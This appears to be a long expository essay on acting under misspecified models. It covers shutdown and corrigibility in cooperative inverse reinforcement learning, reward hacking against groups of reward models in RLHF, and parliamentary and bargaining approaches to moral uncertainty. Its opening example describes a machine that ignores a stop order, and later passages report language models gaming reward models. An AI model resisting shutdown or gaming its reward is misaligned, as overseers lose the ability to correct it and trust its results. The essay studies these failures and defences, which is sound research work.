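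Suppose the machine assigns a 60 per cent chance to a plan being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance to it being worth −20. Going ahead is worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Asking is worth 6 on average, because the person will allow the plan if it is good and block it if it is bad.

Now suppose the plan would spill coffee, which is worth −50 to the person, and none of the machine's hypotheses includes spills. The machine puts half its weight on a hypothesis under which the plan is worth 10 and half on one under which it is worth 2, so the expected value it calculates for going ahead is 6. It also estimates that people stop good plans by mistake 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the expected value of asking to 5.7, so it goes ahead without asking. If the person orders it to stop, the order is a mistake under both hypotheses, so the machine still calculates 6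 for continuing and 0 for obeying.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) studies cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model in which a machine helps a person whose reward it does not know. Carey constructs examples in which errors in the machine's reward hypotheses remove its incentive to follow shutdown orders. He argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, human-verified component being correct, rather than on the whole prior being correct.

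Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related objection, the *problem of fully updated deference*. The machine defers to people because their reactions give it information. Once it has learned everything it can from them, or can learn the rest without letting them interfere, it has no reason left to defer, and it maximises the average over whatever guesses remain.

A fully updated machine could refuse to defer without doing harm if the true reward were on its list and its model of human behaviour were good enough to find it. Both assumptions are in doubt. A machine that has finished learning from a list that omits the true reward ends up confident in a wrong one, as BMA does with plenty of data in the running example.

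A better reply is to include a catch-all hypothesis that the person objects for reasons the machine cannot represent. Catch-all hypotheses usually have no defined likelihood, but this one only has to predict that the person will say stop. Suppose it has a prior of 0.1 and predicts a stop order with certainty, and that the plan is worth −50 if the hypothesis is true. After a stop order, its posterior is 0.69 and the expected value of continuing is about −33, so the machine obeys. A prior of 0.006 would be enough. The designers still have to choose the prior and the size of the loss, and if the person lets many plans go ahead, the machine might take this as evidence against the catch-all.

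Other replies put the safeguard outside the average. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot switch to a safe default policy when it observes a choice it had thought impossible. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot serving an imperfect person can do better by inferring her preferences than by following every order literally. They also found that misspecification erodes this advantage, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience. That seems sensible for orders to stop, where obeying usually does little harm. It is less clearly right for orders to do something, since a person can be wrong about what will help her.

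### Groups of reward models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict these judgements. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A simpler method is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score.

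*Reward hacking* occurs when this process finds answers that score well but are not good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes reward hacking as decision-making under model misspecification, and gives repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers as examples. A reward model can fit the original comparisons well and still fail on the unusual answers that optimisation produces.

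A common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste and colleagues (2024) compared three rules:

- the *mean* of the scores;
- the *minimum*, which is the lowest score that any model gives;
- the *variance-penalised* score, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects all three:

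combined score = −b × ln(the average of e^(−score/b) over the models)

This is the penalised worst-case formula from the discussion of how to act on a distrusted set, with the reward models' scores in place of the utilities. It therefore approaches the mean score as b grows and the minimum score as b shrinks towards zero. For large b, it is approximately the variance-penalised score with λ = 1/(2b), and the two are equal if the scores are normally distributed.

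Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 1 and the other two score it 0, while all ten score a second answer 0.5. The second answer's combined score is 0.5 for every value of b. The table shows the first answer's combined score.

| b | Formula | Variance-penalised score |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (the mean) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.504 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
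| Approaching 0 (the minimum) | 0 | No lower limit |

The first answer has the higher mean score. The formula ranks the rival higher once b falls below about 0.36. At b = 0.3 the two columns rank the answers differently, and at b = 0.1 the variance-penalised score is lower than the score any of the models gave. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the models' scores could justify such a low value. They still recommend the variance version as a default, because small groups give poor estimates of everything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent for five models.

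The value of b is harder to justify. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model near its original behaviour, so developers don't have to tune λ. But they acknowledge that the two numbers have different roles and need not be equal. They also derive an optimistic version of the formula, with both minus signs removed, by treating each score as the logarithm of the probability that the answer is the best one and averaging those probabilities. At b = 0.1, this version scores the first answer 0.98. A developer therefore cannot determine from the scores alone whether disagreement should count for or against an answer. The paper has no experiments comparing the rules, so its contribution is to make their assumptions explicit.

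### Errors that every model shares

None of these rules helps if all ten models make the same mistake. If a bad answer scores 1 under every model, its mean, its minimum and its combined score at every b are all 1, and the variance is zero.

Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because every member shared some failures. Groups did better when their members already differed before training on human judgements than when they began to differ only during that training. Using the minimum of the members' scores could do worse than using the mean when the group was small or its members too similar.

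Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by all the models cannot be detected from their scores alone. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the model's error. If the true quality were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical, and so would anything calculated from them. Disagreement between models therefore reveals only the errors they do not share.

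This is a problem for methods that treat disagreement as a measure of risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking after discounting rewards on which value estimates or human annotators disagree. The method assumes that the error in the reward is, on average, no larger than some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each score, which works as long as the penalty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. An error that all the models make confidently would violate both conditions.

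*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a reward close enough to the true one also improves the true reward, and derives a rate at which averaging more models reduces reward hacking. But the benefit of adding models follows the variance formula given earlier for averages of related timeline forecasts, so it is limited when the models' errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance of the average never falls below half that of a single model, however many models there are. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a group of four models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

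Searching through more answers makes the remaining error worse, because the winning answer tends to be one that the models overrate. Under a condition that normally distributed errors satisfy, Afrin and Shihab bound the average amount by which the group overrates the winner:

√(2 × variance of the group's average error × ln(number of answers))

The bound leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a question, because such an error does not affect which answer is chosen. With five models whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between models, the bound is 0.91 for two answers and 2.04 for 32. If the models' errors were independent, it would be 1.18 for 32 answers.

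They also compared the rules on 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models chose among them.

| Rule | Problems on which the chosen answer was correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |

About 37 per cent of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so every rule failed on most problems. The differences between the mean and the other rules were too small to be statistically reliable. Averaged over all possible groups, five models did better than one by 2.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). The test used one weak answer-writer and one kind of problem, so it is weak evidence of how the rules would compare on stronger systems.

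Training a language model against a group of judges can fail in the same way as choosing among the model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average judgement of four language models as the reward, and one of the four was the model being trained. That model's accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising.

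Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the group, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer. A single stronger reward model is a poor substitute, because random errors in its scores look exactly like an error that all the others share. Afrin and Shihab show that two external measures with unrelated errors solve this problem in theory, but such measures are hard to find in fields other than mathematics and programming. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families on open-ended questions, the models' rankings had a correlation of −0.21.

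### When pessimism fails

Pessimism can fail even when the true reward is among the hypotheses. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a machine that has to pick a good answer from several candidate answers, each either good (1) or bad (0). A pessimistic machine discards any reward hypothesis that conflicts with its data or would make all the candidate answers bad. It then gives each answer the lowest score that any remaining hypothesis assigns.

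Averaging over guesses works in some problems. Suppose the possible answers are numbered, and all those up to an unknown cut-off are good. The lowest-numbered answer is then good under every remaining hypothesis, so the machine picks it and is right.

In another problem, each question has two possible answers. For every question except one, the first answer is good and the second may or may not be. For the exception, the two are swapped. The machine is not told which question is the exception. When it is given a new question, only the first answer is good under one remaining hypothesis, and only the second is good under another. The minimum across hypotheses is 0 for both answers, so the machine has no basis for choosing.

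Averaging handles this case. If there are 1,000 questions, each equally likely to be the exception, and the uncertain answers are good half the time, then the first answer has an average score of 0.9995 and the second 0.5005. The minimum does not depend on how unlikely the new question is to be the exception.

Hanneke and colleagues propose a different solution that needs no prior over the hypotheses. The machine learns from its data to compare two answers at a time, then runs a tournament among the candidates and picks the one with the most wins. They prove that good answers can be learned in this way exactly when there is a limit to the number of pairs of answers across which the hypotheses allow every combination of winners. In the two-answer problem that limit is one pair. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the hypotheses and that the training labels are correct, so the tournament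 does not protect against errors in the human judgements.

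## Moral parliaments when no listed theory is right

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right is in a similar position to a machine trying to learn what a person wants, because no observation will reveal the answer. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, gives several reasons for serious doubt. Philosophers still disagree after centuries of debate, and they have no established method for settling their disputes. Earlier societies accepted slavery and the abandonment of infants, and later generations will probably condemn some of what people accept now.

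One popular response is to average over moral theories, as one would over uncertain facts. *Maximising expected choiceworthiness* (MEC) assigns each option a number for how strongly each theory favours it, and weights that number by the person's *credence*, or degree of belief, in the theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is a book-length defence of this rule.

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) gives the example of a lottery winner choosing between giving to a malaria charity and giving to her family. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which the charity scores 1,000 and her family 10, and 0.6 in a theory of family duties, on which they score 40 and 60. The credence-weighted averages are 424 for the charity and 40 for her family, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) recommends the charity.

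But the two theories have no common unit. Dividing the impartial theory's numbers by 100 doesn't change what the theory implies about these options, but the averages become 28 and 36, and the money goes to the family. A theory with large enough numbers can also determine the result on its own, even if the person thinks it is almost certainly false.

*My Favourite Theory* avoids comparisons by following whichever theory has the highest credence, but it ignores every other theory, however much is at stake.

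### Bostrom's proposal

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested imagining a parliament instead:

1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it.
2. The delegates bargain, and may give up one issue to get their way on another.
3. They vote in the belief that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.
4. The option with the most votes wins.

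The delegates do not know about step 4. If they did, a bloc with 51 per cent of the seats could ignore everyone else. Because they expect a lottery, even a small bloc has something to trade, and because no lottery is actually held, the person avoids acting on an unlucky draw. In Bostrom's illustration, someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism lives selfishly but gives part of their income to research on existential risks.

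Bostrom called the model a metaphor and did not think it exactly right. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, where they named the voting rule *proportional chances voting* and kept the concealed final step.

Suppose a person has three theories, here called Welfare, Duty and Fairness, and three options.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C | Expected score if delegates vote for their favourites | Score if all agree on B |
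|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.40 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 5.75 | 7 |
| Duty | 0.35 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5.0 | 6 |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 3.05 | 8 |

If the delegates each vote for their favourite, they expect A to win with probability 0.40, C with 0.35 and B with 0.25. Welfare's expected score is then 0.40 × 10 + 0.25 × 7 = 5.75. All three theories do better if the delegates agree on B.

My Favourite Theory would choose A. MEC, like the parliament, chooses B if the scores share a unit, but it switches to A if Welfare's scores are four times as large. The parliament still chooses B in that case, because both of the numbers that Welfare's delegates compare grow by the same factor.

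The agreement has to be binding, though. If the others keep to B, Welfare's delegates can raise their expected score from 7 to 8.2 by going back to A. Duty's delegates can raise theirs from 6 to 7.4 by going back to C. If both do so, they end up with 5.75 and 5.0 again.

### Contracts between theories

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) replaces the parliament with a market. Each theory's representative owns a share of a person's resources equal to their credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares alone or sign contracts that benefit everyone involved.

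Kaczmarek and colleagues predict which contract the parties will sign by using John Nash's bargaining solution. It maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal (the *disagreement point*).

In one of their examples, Jane is giving away her savings and has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. If f, c and m are the shares she gives to fertility treatment, contraception and mosquito nets, the scores are

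total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative funds its favourite cause, the two halves of Jane's donation cancel out and both theories score 0. If Jane gives everything to mosquito nets, both score 3, which is the Nash solution. She therefore chooses something that neither theory ranks first.

In some choices, no bargain is possible. Suppose a person has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. The market then gives a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". As an alternative, the three suggest taking the option with the highest probability, as Bostrom does.

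Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that the disagreement point is hard to identify because nobody is really bargaining. The disagreement point might be the lottery over the theories' favourite options, or the worst available score for each theory. Both lead to B in the table above, but they can lead to different choices in other cases.

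An earlier draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). The published version leaves the question open, because a version of MEC that uses the structure of each theory's scores to set its units has many of the same advantages as bargaining.

Bargaining and maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) can select the same option. Suppose one theory scores three options at 1, 0.7 and 0, and another scores them at 0, 0.7 and 1. When the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, MEC on these scales selects the second option, and so does bargaining with each theory's worst score as the disagreement point.

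Newberry and Ord see the parliament's ability to choose compromises that MEC never would as an advantage, but their own voting rule limits it. If the credences were equal and the middle option scored 0.45 on both theories, MEC would reject it. The delegates would reject it too, because each expects 0.5 from a lottery between the extremes. They would accept it only if their theories were averse to risk.

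### How many decisions to bundle

The result also depends on which decisions the delegates consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of extinction. Half her credence is in total utilitarianism, which slightly favours killing one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The other half is in a common-sense theory that strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

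If the delegates consider both decisions at once, they can trade. Jenny then lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, so each theory's delegates get their way on the decision they care about more. If the delegates take the decisions separately, they split evenly on each and have nothing to trade.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that separate votes can produce a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series, while a single vote on a whole life's decisions is too complicated to carry out. Pairwise votes can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They regard this as nearly unavoidable if a method is to stop improbable theories with enormous stakes from determining every choice.

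### Splitting a theory into variants

A list of moral theories, like a list of statistical models, can contain near-duplicates. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten variants, and 10 per cent in egoism. Under My Favourite Theory, this person should follow egoism, because each variant of utilitarianism has only 9 per cent.

Tarsney's version of the rule is meant to avoid this by first combining theories whose scores are comparable. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) presents a case against My Favourite Theory that also applies to Tarsney's version when no two theories have comparable scores.

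In a parliament, the ten variants together have 90 per cent of the seats, however the person divides that share among them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt get the same result in bargaining by raising each theory's gain to the power of its credence before multiplying the results together. Two identical copies of a theory with credences of 0.2 and 0.3 then count exactly as much as one copy with 0.5.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the simpler formula without these powers, which does not have this property. Suppose two theories divide a gain of 1, with the first getting x and the second 1 − x. The product x(1 − x) is highest when x is one half. Listing the first theory twice changes the product to x²(1 − x), which is highest when x is two thirds. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the choice of formula unimportant for their purposes, but it matters for anyone whose list contains duplicates.

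Bostrom's concealed final step can also recreate the problem. Suppose the ten utilitarian variants favour ten slightly different charities but regard them all as nearly equally good. Their delegates expect a lottery, so they have little reason to agree on one charity. Each charity then gets 9 per cent of the votes, and the egoist option wins with 10 per cent. A run-off between the leading options would prevent this.

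### What the seats mean if every theory is false

So far, a credence has meant the probability that a theory is true. Sepielli's *Decision making under moral uncertainty* (2018) discusses whether moral claims can have intermediate probabilities, and treats this as one of the most serious worries about the approach. If no theory on the list is true, what a credence means depends on why none of them is.

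The truth may be a theory that nobody has thought of. Tarsney expects that later generations will reject some current moral beliefs in ways that even the most reflective people today could not guess. When an unlisted theory may be true, credences are still probabilities, but those of the listed theories add up to less than 1, perhaps 0.8. Giving the listed theories all the seats in the parliament amounts to assuming that one of them is true.

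The listed theories may instead be approximations. Utilitarianism might be roughly right about health budgets and badly wrong about promises. A credence in a theory could then be the probability that it is the closest on the list to the truth, which is how Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret a prior over false models. But this requires a measure of closeness between moral theories, and the closest theory may vary between decisions.

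A bargain can still hold when the scores are somewhat inaccurate. In the table, everyone still gains from agreeing on B as long as Welfare scores it above 5.3 and Duty scores it above 4.7. An error that all the theories share is more serious, because their delegates might all agree on something wrong.

If different theories are reliable in different situations, the credences could be adjusted to the context, but *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that this can lead to choosing an option that every theory ranks below another. For example, suppose two theories score one act at 9 and 1, and another at 10 and 2, so both rank the second act higher. If the adjustment puts all the weight on the first theory when assessing the first act, and all of it on the second theory when assessing the second act, the acts score 9 and 2, and the worse act is chosen. Under MEC, using the same credences for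 every option within a decision prevents this.

There may be no moral truth. Every theory that claims to state one would then have a probability of zero, so the parliament's seats would have to represent something else, such as how strongly the person endorses each theory or how likely they would be to endorse it after more thought. A parliament suits this case better than maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) does, because people can bargain over priorities without believing that any of them are correct. However, no fact could then show that someone who gave egoism 90 seats was wrong.

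A person who only suspects that there is no moral truth could give that possibility some seats. Its delegates would have no moral preference between any options. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a theory permits George to buy a car or give the money to charity, and they allow him to spend that theory's share either way. By the same reasoning, a credence of 0.3 in there being no moral truth would leave 30 per cent of a budget free for anything. Under MEC, that credence would not affect the ranking of the options.

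Makins proposes asking how much a person would desire an option if each theory were true, and averaging those desires instead of the theories' own scores. This puts all the theories on one scale, and it works even for a code such as the Ten Commandments, which assigns no numbers. But the weights are still credences in the theories, so we still need an account of what those credences mean when every theory is false.

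### Borrowing the statistical methods

Stacking scores predictions against observed outcomes, and moral theories have no such outcomes to be scored against. The nearest substitute is to score each theory by how well it matches people's judgements about particular cases, such as whether to push a man in front of the trolley. Tarsney notes that many philosophers distrust this evidence, and that nobody has a way to check how reliable a person's moral judgements are. In a society that accepted slavery, this procedure would have given more weight to theories that permitted it. Philosophers also design theories to fit familiar cases, so a good fit may be only weak evidence for a theory.

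A lower learning rate is easier to imitate, since a person can discount arguments. Suppose she hears three arguments that each seem to triple the odds of Welfare against Duty. Starting from even odds, she would reach 27 to 1, or a probability of 0.96 if these were the only two theories. With a learning rate of one third, she would reach 3 to 1, or 0.75.

There is some reason for this discounting. Tarsney cites studies in which people gave ranges that they were 90 per cent sure contained the right answer, and the ranges missed it much more than 10 per cent of the time. He suggests that people are probably overconfident about morality too. But a statistician can choose a learning rate by checking how often her intervals contain the right value, and there is no such check for moral theories. Discounting also adds no new theory to the list.

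A set of credences gives each theory a range of seats. Suppose the person is sure only that her credence in Welfare is between 0.35 and 0.50, with Fairness fixed at 0.25 and Duty taking the rest. Her favourite theory is Duty when her credence in Welfare is 0.35 and Welfare when it is 0.50, so My Favourite Theory switches from C to A. Throughout the range, all three theories gain from agreeing on B, so she does not need a more precise figure. But as with statistical models, the range represents only her uncertainty about which listed theory is right.

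### A seat for unlisted theories

A more direct response is to reserve some seats for theories not on the list, as a statistician might include a catch-all hypothesis. David Moss (2025), in *What are the key uncertainties that are well-suited to a parliamentary approach?*, recommends using parliaments to take account of views in which one has low credence. But unlike a delegate for a known minority view, a delegate for unlisted theories cannot rank A, B and C, because some of those theories would favour each option.

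If the delegate for unlisted theories abstains, its seats have no effect. Voting at random would only add noise. The most promising policy is to vote to keep options open by avoiding irreversible acts, saving some resources and funding more moral inquiry. This would suit many different theories, because people who later discovered one of them could still act on it.

A simple example shows the value of such a seat. Suppose unlisted theories have 20 per cent of the seats, and the other delegates have agreed to spend the whole budget on B. If the delegate for unlisted theories votes to save everything, the others expect B to go ahead with probability 0.8. If they score plans in proportion to the amount spent on B, they would accept any plan that saves less than 20 per cent of the budget and spends the rest on B. The delegate for unlisted theories might accept a guaranteed saving of 10 per cent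 if the first money saved is worth the most. Without such a deal, B would win the actual vote and nothing would be saved.

The parliament also limits the influence of unlisted theories, because none can get more than its share of the seats. Under MEC, a theory that nobody has thought of could dominate the average even with a tiny credence, if its stakes were enormous.

Keeping options open, however, favors some unlisted theories over others. It helps a theory only if someone eventually discovers it, people then act on it, and the delay does little harm. In a society where nobody had yet questioned slavery, a theory condemning it would have required immediate abolition, and waiting would have prolonged the wrong. The seat for unlisted theories is therefore a good reason to keep resources in reserve and avoid irreversible acts when this sacrifices little, but it does not do much to justify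 postponing something that is urgent under several listed theories.

### Harman's objection

Some philosophers think a person's moral credences are the wrong place to start, although uncertainty about facts clearly affects what someone should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a doctor with three drugs for a minor skin complaint. One drug partly cures it. Of the other two, one cures it completely and one kills the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe the partial cure, even though she knows that another drug would be better.

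Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, accepts this for factual uncertainty and denies that it extends to moral uncertainty. Her main argument has two premises:

- If people should act on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view is blameless for following it.
- Such people are not blameless.

It follows that people should not, in general, act on their moral credences. Harman's alternative, which she calls *Actualism*, is that what a person should do usually depends on the true moral theory and on their beliefs about non-moral facts.

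Harman compares two men. Bob is 90 per cent sure that he should keep his promise to teach his daughter to drive, but a speaker has persuaded him that there is a 10 per cent chance that teaching women to drive is gravely wrong. Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s, is 90 per cent sure that he should beat the people he enslaves when they disobey, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this is gravely wrong. Harman thinks that Bob should teach his daughter and that Bernard should not beat anyone.

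These cases are a problem for both parliaments and MEC. If the stakes are the same under the corresponding theories, any method that uses only credences and scores must recommend the cautious option to both men or to neither, and either answer is wrong about one of them.

Harman acknowledges that her second premise is controversial. Tarsney replies to the argument by separating rationality from blame. He holds that a rational person acts on their beliefs about what is valuable, so Bob could be rational in refusing to teach his daughter and still be to blame for it.

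If this reply is right, both views still seem useful. Harman's view, Actualism, explains why someone can deserve blame even after following their credences carefully, but a person who does not know the true theory cannot use it to decide. If no listed theory is true, Actualism still requires them to follow the true one, which they have never heard of, and if there is no moral truth, it gives no guidance.

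### What one parliament recommends under different rules

The research organisation Rethink Priorities built an online tool that applies several of these rules to charitable giving. Users choose a set of worldviews, give each some delegates, and select from 19 hypothetical projects. The tool scores each project under each worldview by combining the project's effects with the worldview's values.

To try it out, Rethink Priorities built a parliament based roughly on a 2019 survey of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates considered nine projects, three each for global health, animal welfare and preventing global catastrophes.

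| Rule | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI safety |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A spread across causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread |

The credences and scores were the same in every row, so the differences come from the rules. Some are easy to explain. Ranked-choice voting always gives all the money to one project, because delegates vote on projects rather than on ways to divide the money. In the tool, each project's returns also diminished as it received more, which encourages spreading money across projects, although the general pattern was the same without that assumption.

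The results also depended on factual assumptions. In a parliament that represented all the worldviews equally, Rethink Priorities made the assumed benefits of one project, which campaigns for laws against existential threats, ten times as large. MEC and Nash bargaining came to favour the project, but approval voting did not.

These results show that a donor has to choose a rule as well as credences, but they cannot show which rule is best. Rethink Priorities set the projects' default benefits partly so that the worldviews' rankings of the projects would be intuitive, so a sensible-looking result is weak evidence for the rule that produced it. Its staff also found it hard to agree on the settings, and they doubt that a scoring system can properly represent duty-based theories.

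The tool describes every worldview by five things: who matters, whether they exist now or later, whether preventing harm counts for more than creating benefits, what makes a life or a society good, and how much risk to accept. Users can change these settings to create new worldviews, but a theory that depended on something else would need a sixth component, which someone would first have to identify.
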